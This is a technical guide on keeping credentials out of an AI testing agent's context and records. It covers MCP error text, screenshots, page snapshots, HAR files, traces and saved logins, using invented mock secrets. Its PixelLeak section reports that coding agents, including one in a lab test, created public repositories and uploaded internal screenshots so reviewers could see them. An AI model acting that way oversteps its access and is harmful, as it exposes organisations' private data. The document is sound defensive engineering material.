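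For TypeScript, lexwhiting's *fix*, proposed in April 2026, would replace the text of unexpected exceptions with "Internal error". It would still let through messages that a developer had marked for the client, as well as the kit's own protocol errors, such as those about invalid parameters. Its test case is an exception containing a database password. A reviewer supported the idea but warned that developers would lose all trace of a failure unless they set up their own logging. The reviewer suggested putting an identifier in the reply so that someone could find the matching log entry. The kit's documentation from July still describes the old behaviour.

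The Python change in version 2 fixed the leak through unexpected exceptions, but it does not cover rejected arguments. The kit checks a tool's arguments before the tool runs, and an argument of the wrong type produces an error that the model can read. The kit depends on Pydantic, a data-checking library whose standard error text includes the rejected value after the label `input_value`. The kit's guide to errors describes giving the model this feedback as a benefit and mentions no step that removes the value. The text of validation errors therefore still needs a filter.

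When a tool call fails validation, the error message may repeat the arguments the model wrote. This can expose a password in some systems, where software between the model and the tool replaces a placeholder with the real password before the arguments are checked. If the model calls the field `passwd` instead of `password`, for example, the check can fail and the error can return the real password to the model. The harness can avoid this by checking the arguments while they still contain the placeholder and substituting the password afterwards.

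Developers can also undo the Python protection without noticing. The kit passes on the message of a `ToolError`, the exception type intended for the model, so a developer who catches a database error and copies its text into a `ToolError` puts the connection string back into the reply. A fixed message such as "The invoice database did not respond" gives the agent enough information. Protocol errors, which go to the harness instead of into a tool result, are no safer, because the Python kit forwards their text unchanged and the specification allows the harness to show them to the model.

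### Quiet defaults and typed results

The simplest control is for tools to omit secret values from their output. A command that sets a header can print `Header set: Authorization` without the value, and a form listing can show that the password field is filled without showing its contents. fredluz proposed this masking for Browse, with a `--show-secrets` option for users who explicitly consent to raw output. In a test harness, the operator should control such an option, because a model might switch it on while diagnosing a failed login.

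A tool can also return a summary first and give details only on request. In version 0.0.72 of Playwright MCP, Microsoft changed the network tool to return a numbered list of requests, so the model must make a second call to get the headers or body of one of them. Listing requests therefore no longer exposes every session cookie to the model. The second call can still return secrets, so its output needs a filter, and the URLs in the list may contain signatures or reset codes.

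Sometimes a script needs a secret that the model doesn't. Microsoft's notes for Playwright CLI 0.1.5 show a command that reads the session cookie straight into a shell variable:

```
TOKEN=$(playwright-cli --raw cookie-get session_id)
```

The shell stores the cookie in `$TOKEN` and prints nothing, so the model can use the variable in the next command while seeing only its name. This is easy to break. The cookie appears in the output if the model runs the same command without assigning its output to the variable, or turns on a mode in which the shell prints each command with its values filled in.

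A stronger measure is to have the tool return a typed result, a small record with agreed fields such as `{"invoice_id": 1043, "status": "created"}`, instead of everything the script printed. The Model Context Protocol supports this with an output schema, a formal description of the fields a result may have. If the harness discards the captured text and passes on only the record, a leftover debug line cannot reach the model's context.

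Several details can weaken this arrangement:

- For compatibility with older software, the specification recommends that a tool also return the same record as ordinary text. A filter has to treat both copies.
- An object schema normally accepts extra fields unless it forbids them. If a tool passes on an application's whole response, an unexpected `access_token` field can get through validation.
- The TypeScript kit doesn't check error results against the schema at all.

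Typed results can also include a handle, a name for something the server keeps open, such as a logged-in browser session. The specification advises servers to verify on every call that the caller is allowed to use the handle. If a server can't identify callers, anyone with the handle can use the session, so the handle is itself a secret.

If the harness discards printed output, the agent loses the messages that explain why a script failed. The harness can save the full text where people can read it and give the model the exit code (the number a program returns to indicate success or failure) and the error type. The saved copy then needs the same protection as any other record of the run.

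### Keeping secrets out of arguments and environments

A tool can't print a secret it never received. Chen and colleagues found 110 issues in 77 skills that passed credentials in command-line arguments, process parameters or web addresses. Other programs on the same machine can often read a running program's arguments, and agent frameworks may log them with each call. If the model writes the command, it already has any secret in the arguments. Instead, the model can name an account, and the harness can supply the password to the tool through a private channel, such as a file that only the tool can read.

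Environment variables need similar care because a program normally passes all of its variables to every program it starts. If the harness holds the model provider's API key in its environment, a script that lists its own variables will print that key along with the application's settings. The harness should start each tool with an empty environment and add only the variables the tool needs. In the Playwriter case, this would have limited the dump to a few values. With a proxy at the network boundary, even those values can be dummies.

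### Filtering errors as well as successes

Some secrets will still appear in output, so the harness needs a filter. Chen and colleagues recommend that frameworks remove recognisable credentials from standard output before it enters the model context. This is safest at the single point where the harness appends text to the prompt, because filters inside individual tools are easy to bypass. For months, Playwright MCP redacted tool responses but not its saved console logs.

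A filter at that point has to receive everything, including successful results, error messages, standard error, console messages and partial output from commands that timed out. An error handler that writes directly to the prompt would bypass the filter, and exceptions are especially likely to contain a raw connection string. For unexpected exceptions, the harness can build a new message from the tool's name, the error type and a log identifier, without copying any of the original text.

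Many harnesses shorten long output, and they should filter out secrets before they do. If a harness cuts the text first, it may leave only the first part of a token, which no longer matches the stored value, so the filter misses it. The filter can also miss a token split between two pieces of output, so the harness should collect the pieces before filtering them.

Even a well-placed filter catches only values it has been given or patterns it has rules for, and Belt's `s3rvice` was neither long nor random enough to stand out. An agent that writes its own scripts can also print a secret in a form that filters aren't built to match, such as one character per line while debugging an encoding problem. The surest protection is to give the process that runs those scripts as few real secrets as possible.

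## Secrets in screenshots and page snapshots

Many browser agents receive a screenshot of the page, a page snapshot (a text description of the page's elements and their contents), or both. A text filter can't search a screenshot for secrets because it is an image. It can search a snapshot, but the snapshot may contain secrets that never appear on the screen.

### How an image reaches the model

When an agent takes a screenshot, the browser saves the page as a compressed image file. The harness usually encodes that file as a string of characters and attaches it to the next prompt. The provider's software decodes the image, and the model can then read the words in it. A harness that resends its history at every step resends the image too.

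If a screenshot shows the API key `mock-key-7d20`, the image file stores the key as pixel colours rather than text. A filter that searches the prompt for `mock-key-7d20` finds no match, even if it decodes the file first, because decoding produces only pixel colours.

Browser Use's current version protects secrets much better in text than in images. In text, the library recognises a stored secret even if it is reversed, in capitals, or encoded in base64 or hexadecimal. But Browser Use states that the library does not redact screenshots, so a value typed into a visible field "reaches the model as an image". The library also sends unredacted screenshots to its judge, a model that assesses the run, so the secret can reach a second model.

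### One settings page in three forms

In the invoicing test, the agent checks whether an accountant can create an API key. The settings page asks for the account password first, and the credential store fills it in. The application then shows the new key once, with a warning to copy it, and leaves the password field filled. A page snapshot in Playwright's format might look like this, with invented values:

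```
- heading "API keys" [level=1] [ref=e3]
- textbox "Confirm password" [ref=e5]: mock-pw-93     <-- SECRET: password
- text: Copy this key now. You will not see it again.
- textbox "New key" [ref=e8]: mock-key-7d20           <-- SECRET: API key
- button "Copy" [ref=e9]
- link "Download key file" [ref=e10]:
  - /url: /keys/file?token=mock-dl-31                 <-- SECRET: download token
```

The labels such as `e9` let the model choose an element to click. The screenshot and the page's underlying HTML each reveal a different set of secrets:

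| Secret | Screenshot | Page snapshot | HTML |
|---|---|---|---|
| New API key | Readable | Included | Usually included |
| Password in a masked field | Dots only | Included by some tools | Usually absent |
| Token in the download link | Not visible | Included | Included |
| Signing secret in a page script | Not visible | Absent | Included |

The password is usually absent from the HTML because typing changes the field's current value, which the browser holds separately. An agent that can run code in the page can still read that value. According to a complaint to the W3C (2016), the web's main standards body, anyone with access to the browser could also use its inspection tools to read a password behind the dots.

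Link addresses are easy to overlook because a person sees only the words "Download key file". Vitest's *ARIA Snapshots*, which documents a similar format, confirms that snapshots include link addresses and adds that they omit elements the page has hidden. Those elements remain in the HTML, so returning the page's source exposes more than returning a snapshot.

Vitest snapshots also replace line breaks and repeated spaces with single spaces. If the application displays a private key over several lines, the snapshot contains it on one line, and a filter that searches for the original with its line breaks will miss it. The harness should normalise whitespace in both the stored value and the snapshot before comparing them.

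### Whether snapshots contain typed passwords

Snapshots made with Playwright's method probably do contain passwords. Playwright's *chore: treat input value as text in templates*, the change that added field values to snapshots, copies the current value of every input field, including password fields. Playwright's *Release notes* for versions 1.55 to 1.65 list several later changes to snapshots, such as leaving out text inside a closed section of the page, but none that hides passwords. Docs.rs' *browser-use 0.2.3*, a separate Rust library with code based on Playwright's, skips the values of checkboxes, radio buttons and file pickers but copies those of password fields.

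This evidence is indirect, because a developer could have changed Playwright's code without a release note. An operator can check directly by typing a dummy password into a masked field and requesting a snapshot. The dummy password should not be in Playwright's secrets file, or the filter will hide the result.

The model may not need to request a snapshot. Playwright's *Snapshots* explains that most tools return a fresh one after each action, so the reply to "type the password" can contain the password. Playwright's secrets filter should remove that password if the operator has listed it, but not the new API key. It can also miss a one-time code if the page has a separate box for each digit, because the snapshot then lists six single digits instead of the whole code.

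Other tools build snapshots from the browser's accessibility tree, the description of a page that browsers give to screen readers. The browser itself may mask passwords in this tree. In WebKit's *password-field-value-expected.txt*, part of a test for the engine behind Apple's Safari, the expected value of a password field is a row of bullets. Glama's *take snapshot* reproduces code from Chrome DevTools MCP, which connects models to Chrome and builds its snapshots from the accessibility tree. Chrome uses a different engine from Safari, so an operator should repeat the dummy-password test in Chrome.

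Masking in the accessibility tree has also failed. A web page can use one element to label another, and in WebKit, an element labelled by a password field could receive the password as its description. *AX* (McHugh, 2022) reported the flaw, which WebKit has since fixed.

### Show buttons, QR codes and the rest of the screen

Many login forms have a "show" button that makes the password readable, usually by changing the field's type from `password` to `text`. A screenshot taken then will show the password, and the field no longer has the type that causes the browser to mask its value in the accessibility tree. BFIT-Bund, a German federal body for accessible software, tells developers to use the `password` type so that screen readers don't read the value out.

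A testing agent has a good reason to press a password field's "show" button, because the button can break. The harness can let the model type an invented password, press "show", and check that the same characters appear. The real password isn't needed until the form is submitted.

QR codes cause a different problem. When a user turns on one-time codes, the application normally displays a QR code for an authenticator app to scan. The pattern usually encodes an address like this one:

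```
otpauth://totp/Invoices:accountant?secret=MOCKSEED&issuer=Invoices
```

The `secret` value is the seed, which works until the user sets up a new one. To avoid exposing a stored seed, Browser Use types only the current six-digit code. But if the agent tests the set-up page, the application creates a new seed and displays it.

The page often prints the seed as text for people who can't scan the QR code, and a snapshot will include that text even if it doesn't include the code's contents. The seed may also appear in the HTML as part of the QR image's URL. Text recognition can't read the seed from the QR code in a screenshot, so the harness also needs a QR decoder. Even if the model can't decode the QR code, anyone who opens the transcript can scan it with a phone.

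Some agents take pictures of the whole desktop instead of just the page. This adds several sources of secrets:

- **The address bar.** It can show a password reset code or a login code that is nowhere on the page. Many browser tools also report the address as text, so removing the bar from the picture doesn't close this path.
- **Notifications.** A message from a chat or email program can appear over the browser, perhaps with a one-time code that belongs to an employee and has nothing to do with the test.
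- **Autofill suggestions.** modi2918, in *API Key is exposed in browser autofill/autocomplete suggestion dropdown*, describes a WordPress settings form on which the browser offered a previously entered API key in plain text.
- **Open developer tools.** These panels can display cookies, request headers and console messages, the same material that reaches the model through the listings covered in the previous section.

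Capturing only the page removes most of these from the image. If the test needs the whole desktop, for example to check a file-saving window, the agent should have a separate desktop that nobody uses for email. A fresh browser profile also avoids suggestions from earlier work. Playwright's `--isolated` option keeps the profile in memory without saving it to disk.

### Working without images

An operator can keep all images from the model. In Browser Use's older 0.x versions, `use_vision=False` does this. The library has since changed how it handles secrets, so it's worth confirming that the setting still works after an upgrade. Playwright's browser server sends images by default, but `--image-responses omit` turns this off.

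Without images, the model can still use the snapshot to click buttons, fill in forms and check an invoice total. But it can't tell that a cookie banner covers the total or that two columns overlap. It also gets little from a canvas, an area where a script draws directly, because the snapshot omits the elements inside the drawing. Playwright recommends adding screenshots for canvas applications, charts and pages with many images.

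Some of this checking doesn't need a model. On the operator's machine, the harness can compare each screenshot with an approved one and report only which regions have changed. This catches a button that has moved, but it doesn't show the model whether a new page looks right.

An API key on the page stays in the snapshot when images are switched off. Playwright's `--snapshot-mode=none` stops the server from automatically attaching snapshots to its replies. The model can then request one part of the page or search for an element, so it receives fewer secrets by accident. But it can still request the part with the key, and search results include some surrounding lines. The harness therefore has to filter snapshots even when images are switched off.

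`omit` controls only what Playwright's server returns. An agent with another tool that opens image files may still be able to load a saved screenshot.

### Covering secrets before the image leaves

If the test needs images and the application's developers know where a secret will appear, the harness can hide that element just before the capture and restore it afterwards. *Hide Input Fields Before Taking A Screenshot* demonstrates an easy version, which changes a text field's type to `password` so that the browser draws dots instead of the text. On the settings page, this would hide the new API key in the screenshot, but not in a snapshot that copies field values. It works only for input fields, so a key printed as ordinary text needs a cover drawn over it.

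This method depends on an accurate list of elements. If a developer moves the key to a pop-up window, the old rule no longer matches and the next screenshot shows the key. On pages where secrets are expected, the harness should not take a screenshot if it can't find the element it should cover. It also has to make sure the page doesn't redraw after the element is covered and before the screenshot is taken.

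Steel, a company that runs browsers for agents, does something similar for logins. Steel's *Keep Login Secrets Out of Browser-Agent Prompts* describes a beta service that fills in the stored login and, with the option `blurFields`, blurs those fields. The option is on when the operator enables credentials without further settings. Steel warns that blurring protects only the values the service has filled in and that operators should treat the rest of the logged-in page as sensitive. The new API key would therefore remain readable.

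A harness can use the page snapshot to find secrets in a screenshot without a list of elements. Playwright can add each element's position and size to the snapshot, so the harness can search the snapshot for secrets and paint over the elements that contain them in the screenshot. The positions are in CSS pixels, the units in which web pages measure layout, but a high-resolution screenshot may have two or more dots per CSS pixel. A harness that confuses the two will cover the wrong part of the picture. Since version 0.0.77, Playwright's server has let the operator choose which kind of screenshot to take, according to Microsoft's release notes for that version.

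The map doesn't include text inside pictures, charts or canvases. For these, the harness can run optical character recognition (OCR) on the operator's machine to extract the text. It then compares the text with known secrets and patterns, and covers any matches before sending the image to the model.

A single OCR error can make a search for the exact key fail. OCR software can confuse the digit 0 with the letter O, or 1 with a lowercase l, and a random key has no surrounding words to help correct the mistake. If the software reads each character correctly 99% of the time and its errors are independent, it reads a 40-character key without any mistake in 0.99^40, or about 67%, of cases. An exact search would miss the key in the other third. If the harness accepts a match with up to two wrong characters, it finds the key about 99% of the time.

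That calculation is only an illustration, and it applies only to secrets whose values the harness already knows. For a discovered secret, the harness has to rely on patterns, and a misread character can also stop a pattern from matching. Looser patterns find more secrets but also hide invoice numbers and order codes that the agent needs to read. Neither Steel nor Browser Use reports measured recall for secrets in images, so an operator has to measure it on the application's own screens, with its fonts, colours and window sizes.

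### Why a solid cover is safer than blur

Blurring replaces each pixel with a weighted average of the pixels around it. Pixelation divides the image into blocks and gives each block its average colour. Both results still depend on the original text, so an attacker can test guesses against them.

The attacker needs the font and roughly the right position, and can easily get both from the readable text nearby. They draw a candidate character, blur it in the same way and compare the result with the image. If each blurred character depends mostly on one original character, they can work through the key from left to right. A 20-character key made of letters and digits has 62 possibilities for each position, so recovering it takes at most about 1,240 trials. Guessing the whole key at once could take up to 62^20 trials, or about 7 × 10^35.

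Heavier blur mixes more characters together and makes the comparison harder, but the operator can't easily tell how much is enough. The model might be able to read a lightly blurred password without any special method. A solid rectangle contains no information about the characters beneath it, because its colour is the same whatever they were.

The rectangle still has to be opaque and slightly larger than the text. A fixed width is better, because an exact fit reveals the secret's length. The harness should also draw the rectangle into the image's pixels, because some file formats store a cover as a separate layer that a reader can remove. The uncovered original should either never be written to disk or get the same protection as the credential store.

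### Pausing capture during login

A harness can also stop taking screenshots while a password is on the screen, pausing before the credential store fills in the form and resuming once the browser has left the login page. Cloudflare's hosted browser service has a similar pause for handing control to a person. The script calls `Cloudflare.handoff` with instructions and waits for the `Cloudflare.handoffComplete` event, according to Cloudflare's changelog. The update doesn't mention screenshots, but the call and the event would be natural points to stop and restart them.

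The pause has to cover every source of images. Since version 1.59, Playwright can stream frames from a page while it records a video, and the example in its release notes passes each frame to a vision model. Blocking only the screenshot command would leave that stream running. Snapshots need the same pause if they include field values.

Failed logins are harder to handle. If the application rejects the password and shows the form again with the field filled, a harness that restarts capture after a fixed delay would take a screenshot of the filled form. The harness should clear the password field before restarting capture, or keep capture paused and report the failure as text.

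Approval steps create a similar gap. Steel lets the operator switch off automatic submission so that a person or program can check the address before the login. The filled form stays on the screen during that check.

During a pause, the test can't visually check the filled login form or error messages that appear only briefly. The agent can examine the empty form beforehand, and it can use an invented account to trigger the errors. Operators who don't need to test the login can start the browser with a saved session, so that no password appears. Neither the pause nor a saved session protects the API key that the application displays on the settings page after login.

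### PixelLeak: screenshots that agents published

A screenshot can also leak without the model reading it. Testing agents often save images as evidence for a bug report, and a person or another tool then has to deliver them, which can expose them. Glow's *PixelLeak*, published in September 2026, reports that developers at over 300 organisations had published more than 13,000 internal images on GitHub, a site where programmers store and review code. The images were in more than 900 repositories, or project folders.

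According to Glow, the cases it investigated began when a developer asked a coding agent to prove that a visual change worked. GitHub lets people attach images to a code review through its website, but the agents worked from a command line that had no equivalent. The agents instead put the images in a public repository to show them to reviewers.

In 93% of cases, the images were in a repository an employee had created under their own username, so a company that checked only its official GitHub account would have missed them. About a third of the affected organisations had developers using gitshot, a small tool that publishes screenshots for code reviews. At one software vendor, more than a dozen agents had saved the method as a skill within a week, and they uploaded over a thousand screenshots and recordings.

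Glow also reproduced the behaviour in its laboratory. The researchers gave Claude Code, running Opus 5, a private repository with a version of Minesweeper, and asked it to change the colour of the header and show them the result. The agent worked out that GitHub couldn't display images from a private repository in the review, so it created a new public repository and put two screenshots there. This shows that an ordinary request can cause the leak without an attacker, but Glow doesn't report how many times it ran the test, so the failure rate is unknown.

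PixelLeak concerns images that agents exposed to the public, so it is not evidence about secrets entering the model context. Glow's examples are mostly customer billing records, financial consoles and unreleased features, not passwords or keys. Glow sells security software and therefore benefits from concern about such leaks. Markovic (2026), in *AI coding agents leaked 13,000 internal company screenshots to public GitHub repos*, reports the same figures and notes that Glow did not name the organisations, which makes the counts hard for outsiders to check.

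The same thing could happen to a screenshot of the invoicing application's new API key. Switching off the model's image input wouldn't prevent this, because an agent can upload a file without looking at it. Glow warns that scanners which search repositories for leaked secrets "read text, not pixels", so they may not catch the key afterwards. The operator should give the agent a private place to store its evidence and an account that can't create public repositories. The harness should cover secrets before saving an image as well as before sending one to the model.

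## Secrets in downloaded files and test recordings

A file on disk can expose a secret to the model long after the response or page that first contained it is gone. When the agent tries the application's download buttons, it may save exports, configuration backups, log bundles, invoices and archives. The test also records network logs, browser traces, videos, saved logins, transcripts and the evidence packages that accompany bug reports.

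### Files that the application hands over

An agent testing a download usually has to open the file to find out whether it is correct. The harness can often check this without showing the model the whole file.

| File | Secrets it may contain | What the harness could return instead |
|---|---|---|
| Configuration export | Webhook signing secret, mail server password | Names of settings, values of harmless ones |
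| Database backup | Password hashes and API keys of every user | Table names and row counts |
| Log bundle | Session cookies, password reset links | Error types, times and counts |
| Invoice as PDF | Payment link, bank details | Invoice number, dates and total |
| Archive | Anything, including further archives | Number, types and sizes of the files |

In the invoicing application, an administrator can download the settings as a backup, and the agent's task is to check that the backup is complete. The webhook signing secret travels to the model in four steps:

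1. The model clicks "Export configuration". The browser saves `config-export.zip`, and the tool reports only the file's name.
2. The model runs a command to unpack the archive, which prints the names of the files inside.
3. The model opens `settings.json` with a file-reading tool.
4. The harness appends the contents to the prompt.

The file might look like this, with invented values:

```
{
  "company": "Example Ltd",
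  "invoice_prefix": "INV",
  "webhooks": [{
    "url": "https://books.example/hooks",
    "signing_secret": "mock-wh-51c0"              <-- SECRET: signing secret
  }]
}
```

### Why a filter on HTTP responses misses the export

The export passes through an HTTP response filter only in step 1, while it is still a ZIP archive. Compression replaces text with shorter codes, so the string `mock-wh-51c0` normally doesn't appear in the archive's bytes. A proxy that decompresses responses doesn't solve this, because it removes only the compression added for the transfer, not the archive's own.

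Other binary formats pose the same problem. An `.xlsx` spreadsheet is a ZIP archive, and a PDF usually stores its text in compressed form. Even if the file were unpacked, the filter would need a rule for fields such as `signing_secret`, because nobody gave it the secret's value in advance.

By step 3 the secret is readable text, but it now comes from the disk. If the operator has attached the filter only to the HTTP tool, the file reader's output goes unfiltered. This can happen with ordinary pages too. In Playwright's *Quick Start* for its command-line version, each command returns a link to a page snapshot saved on disk. A filter on the command's output would find only a file name, and the model would then read the snapshot with a different tool.

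Secrets can also reach the model through previews and summaries. The application may display the first lines of an export before the download, so the model receives them as part of the page. A harness may also use a second model to summarise a long file. That model then receives any secret in the file, and its summary may repeat it.

Some model providers let a program upload a file separately and refer to it in the prompt by an identifier. The provider's software then extracts the text from the file. A filter that searches the outgoing prompt finds only the identifier, so the harness has to inspect the file for secrets before uploading it.

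### HAR files

An HTTP archive, or HAR file, is a text record of the requests a browser sent and the responses it received. Developers use HAR files to investigate faults, and some testing products take them as input. GitLab's *Create HAR files* explains how to use them for API fuzz testing, which sends unexpected inputs to an application to find bugs. GitLab warns that the files may contain authentication tokens, API keys and session cookies.

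This shortened extract records the test accountant's login:

```
{
  "request": {
    "method": "POST",
    "url": "https://staging.example/login",
    "postData": {"text": "email=acct&password=mock-pw-93"}   <-- SECRET: password
  },
  "response": {
    "status": 200,
    "headers": [{"name": "Set-Cookie",
                 "value": "session=mock-c71ab9"}],           <-- SECRET: session cookie
    "cookies": [{"name": "session",
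                 "value": "mock-c71ab9"}],                   <-- SECRET: the same cookie
    "content": {"text":
      "{\"access_token\": \"mock-a4e7d02\"}"}                <-- SECRET: access token
  }
}
```

The password appears here because the tool typed the real one into the browser instead of leaving the swap to a proxy.

A script that removes secrets from HAR files has to remove every copy of them. When Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome, writes these files, it stores each cookie in both the headers and a separate list, and each query parameter in both the URL and another list.

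The script also has to decode response bodies. According to the HAR documentation on pkg.go.dev, a body can be plain text or encoded, for example as base64. Base64 turns each group of three bytes into four characters, so the encoded form of a secret depends on its position in the body. For example, `key` becomes `a2V5` on its own but `IGtleQ==` with a single space in front of it. A filter that searches for the encoded secret can therefore miss it, unless it allows for all three possible positions or decodes the body first.

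When a person exports a HAR file, Chrome now leaves out cookies and the `Authorization` header unless the user has enabled a separate export with sensitive data, as Chromium's *[network] Export sanitized HARs by default* describes. The cleaning code doesn't touch URLs, posted data, response bodies or other headers such as `X-Api-Key`. In the extract above, it would remove both copies of the cookie and leave the password and the access token.

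Even this modest cleaning hinders some investigations. *What is a HAR file?*, a support page from the software company Posit, notes that Chromium-based browsers have sanitized these files since version 130. It then explains how to export the unsanitized file, because Posit's engineers need the missing headers for most troubleshooting.

### Browser traces

Playwright's *Tracing*, a set of instructions for agents that use the command-line version, lists what a trace contains: every action, the page structure before and after it, screenshots, console messages, and the headers and bodies of all requests and responses. Its "Capturing Evidence" example fills in a card number, expiry date and security code at a checkout while the trace is running. The card number is a standard dummy, but an agent that did the same on a login page would save the password in the trace.

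The model can make such a recording on its own initiative. Playwright's *Tracing* page for its MCP server documents two tools, one that starts a trace and one that stops it, which are available if the operator has enabled the developer tools. Both return links to the action log, the network log and the saved resources, and the links work while the recording is in progress.

Upgrading Playwright can also add data to recordings. According to its release notes, HAR files and traces have included WebSocket requests since version 1.61. Operators who clean their recordings with scripts written for an older version should check that the scripts cover the new entries.

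Shared test servers often mask secrets in their logs. *How Playwright Tests Leak Data (and How to Stop It)*, a guide from Currents, which sells a dashboard for test results, points out that this masking covers only log output. Traces, HAR files and saved logins still contain the unmasked values, and anyone who can download the test's files can read them.

### Saved login state

Logging in before every test takes time, so test software can save a logged-in session and reload it later. According to Hyperping's guide to browser testing, the saved file is plain JSON with a list of cookies and a list of websites with their local storage. Local storage lets a page's scripts keep data in the browser, and some applications put tokens there.

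```
{
  "cookies": [{
    "name": "session",
    "value": "mock-c71ab9",                       <-- SECRET: session cookie
    "domain": "staging.example",
    "httpOnly": true
  }],
  "origins": [{
    "origin": "https://staging.example",
    "localStorage": [{
      "name": "refresh_token",
      "value": "mock-rb81a55"                     <-- SECRET: refresh token
    }]
  }]
}
```

Anyone who loads this file into a browser is logged in as the test accountant until the session ends. The cookie's `httpOnly` setting does not protect it from someone who reads the file.

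Playwright's *Authentication* warns that the file could let someone impersonate the user or test account, and strongly discourages putting it in any code repository, even a private one. It recommends saving the file in `playwright/.auth` and adding that folder to `.gitignore`, which lists files for the version-control program Git to leave out. This helps against accidental publication, but the folder is still inside the project, where a coding agent with access can open an ignored file as easily as any other.

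Playwright can now simulate passkeys, which replace the password with a private key that normally stays on the user's device. Playwright's *Credentials* describes how to save a test passkey, including its private key, either in a separate file or with the rest of the login state. The saved passkey keeps working after logout, until someone removes it from the account.

The model may not need to open the file. The `cookie-list` command in Playwright's *Storage & Authentication* prints every cookie with its value. Block's *web_getStorageState* documents a tool that returns the complete login state as text and marks the tool as visible to the model. Such commands help diagnose failed logins, but an operator who wants to keep sessions from the model has to remove these tools from its tool list or filter their output.

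### The Okta breach of 2023

Attackers have used session tokens from HAR files to take over real accounts. Okta, which provides login services to other organisations, routinely asked customers to upload HAR files so that its support staff could reproduce problems. Bradbury (2023), then Okta's chief security officer, disclosed in *Tracking Unauthorized Access to Okta's Support System* that an attacker had used a stolen credential to view some of these uploads.

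*Unauthorized Access to Okta's Support Case Management System* (Bradbury, 2023) gave a fuller account two weeks later. Between 28 September and 17 October 2023, the attacker had access to files associated with 134 customers. Some were HAR files containing session tokens, which the attacker used to hijack the sessions of five customers. The attacker got in through a service account, a login meant for software, whose password had been saved in an employee's personal Google account. Okta believes the password most likely leaked through a compromise of that Google account or of the employee's personal device.

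Okta failed to spot the suspicious downloads in its logs for 14 days of its investigation. The support system logged one type of event when someone opened a file from a support case and another when someone went directly to the list of files, as the attacker did. Okta's investigators had been looking at access to cases, and they found the other events only after BeyondTrust, one of the affected customers, gave them a suspicious network address.

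Okta disabled the service account on 17 October and revoked the tokens in the HAR files it had identified. It then discovered that its logs were missing the attacker's final hours of activity, found more downloaded files, and revoked the tokens in those on 19 October. Bradbury later added in *October Customer Support Security Incident* that the attacker had also downloaded a report of names and email addresses.

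The case shows that a token in a diagnostic file can work for someone else days after the recording, and that a company may struggle to work out who has read the file. A team that stores its agents' traces should therefore log every way of opening them, including bulk downloads and direct access to the storage folder. No language model was involved, so the case isn't evidence of how often secrets reach a model's context.

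### When a saved file returns to the model

A harness can filter everything the model sees during a test and still expose a secret later through a saved trace. Suppose it keeps the accountant's access token out of the model's context but saves an unfiltered trace for the developers. The test fails, and a second agent is asked to explain the failure. It opens the trace and reads the token in the first request.

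Agents work better with text than with Playwright's graphical trace viewer. According to *Debugging with AI agents*, a guide from the monitoring vendor Checkly, Playwright 1.59 added `npx playwright trace`, which prints a trace's actions, network requests, console messages and errors. After a failed test, Playwright also saves `error-context.md`, which contains the error, the test's source code and a page snapshot. Checkly reports that an agent with access to the project will usually read this file without being told to. If the test failed on the settings page, the snapshot could include the newly created API key.

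An agent may also read the file for reasons other than investigating a failure. Ridge Security lists retries, caches, conversation history and later requests for a report among the places where secrets resurface. A reporting agent may copy a request from a HAR file into a bug ticket as evidence. A memory feature, which saves notes from one run for use in the next, may record that a particular token gave access to the administrative pages. The next run then starts with that token in its prompt.

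Tuesday's filter may also be weaker than Monday's. During the login, the harness can record the new access token and search for it from then on. If it discards its list of recorded tokens at the end of the run, the next day's filter can only recognise the token in the saved trace by its format or field name. Cleaning the file while the list still exists is more reliable.

Many access tokens will have expired by the time another agent reads them, but refresh tokens, signing secrets and one-time code seeds often stay valid much longer.

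### Quarantining and parsing downloads

The harness can save each download in a quarantine folder that the agent's tools cannot open, and give the model only a description. For the configuration export, ordinary software on the operator's machine unpacks the archive, reads the settings and returns the fields on an allowlist:

```
config-export.zip: 1 file, opened without errors
settings.json: valid JSON
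  company:                     "Example Ltd"
  invoice_prefix:              "INV"
  webhooks[0].url:             present, value withheld
  webhooks[0].signing_secret:  present, value withheld
```

The model can now check that the backup includes the webhook settings. It can also report that the export contains a signing secret in plain text, which may be a security flaw. To check that the backup restores correctly, the harness can upload the original file to a fresh copy of the application without the model reading it.

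The harness needs a parser for each format that matters. An attacker may have prepared the files, so the harness should run the parser in a sandbox. A tiny archive can expand until it fills the disk, so the harness should also limit the unpacked size and the number of nested archives. If the parser can't open a file, perhaps because the file is password-protected, the harness should keep it in quarantine.

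Some tests need a file's full text, for example to find a misplaced line in a log bundle. The harness then has to filter out secrets when the file is read, after unpacking and decoding. The filter should cover every tool that can open a file, including the shell, PDF readers and image viewers, as well as uploads to the model provider. Playwright's secrets option redacts plain text in its own server's replies, so it can't filter what a separate file reader returns.

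### Recording less

The safest recordings never contain the secret. Playwright's *Tracing* reference for programmers describes several settings that reduce what a recording holds:

- **`content: 'omit'`** leaves response bodies out of a HAR file. The access token in the login response disappears, but the headers remain.
- **`urlFilter`** records only requests whose addresses match a pattern, so an operator can limit the file to the invoice pages and leave out the login.
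- **`mode: 'minimal'`** keeps only what is needed to replay the traffic and drops cookie information, among other things. Its purpose is replay, so operators should search a sample file for a known session cookie before relying on it.
- **`snapshots: false`** turns off both page snapshots and network activity in a trace. The log of actions remains, and it can include text that the agent typed.

None of these settings removes only the `Authorization` header, so a harness that needs the other headers has to remove that one from the file before saving it in a shared place.

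Currents recommends starting the trace after login. This keeps the password and the login response out of the trace, but the browser sends its session cookie with every later request, and the trace records those headers. Currents also suggests keeping traces only for failed tests. This reduces the number of files, but the remaining traces are more likely to contain error pages, and they are the ones another agent will probably open. Videos need the same care as screenshots, since a secret is readable in every frame where it appears.

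Developers lose useful evidence when a recording omits bodies and headers. A team can keep a full copy in restricted storage for human use and give agents a reduced one. The two copies should be in separate places, because an agent looking for the cause of a failure has good reason to open the more detailed file.

### Keeping saved logins out of reach and deleting old files

Saved login state belongs outside the agent's workspace, the folder its tools may read. According to a Mintlify-hosted guide to Playwright's MCP server, the server limits file access to the workspace by default, and operators should store sensitive files elsewhere. But the limit applies only to that server. An agent that can also run shell commands may be able to read any file its user account can read, so the harness should keep the login file under a different account or on another machine. The harness can then load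 the file into the browser and tell the model only that an `accountant` session is open.

Each file also needs a deletion date. The defaults in test software mostly serve purposes other than removing secrets. Playwright's instructions for agents suggest deleting traces after seven days to save disk space, and its `outputMaxSize` setting removes output files once their total size exceeds a limit. On a project with little activity, a size limit might leave an old login file in place for months. Playwright's test runner empties its output folder before each run, so the last run's files stay there until somebody starts another.

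A better schedule depends on how long the secrets remain useful. When the run ends, the harness can delete saved logins and downloads, but keep cleaned traces until the developers have dealt with the bug. It should also log out and revoke the refresh token then, because deleting local files doesn't remove copies in a bug tracker or at the model provider, which has its own retention period. Revocation makes the session tokens in those copies unusable, provided the application ends the session. But the webhook signing secret in the configuration export stays valid until someone replaces it in the application.

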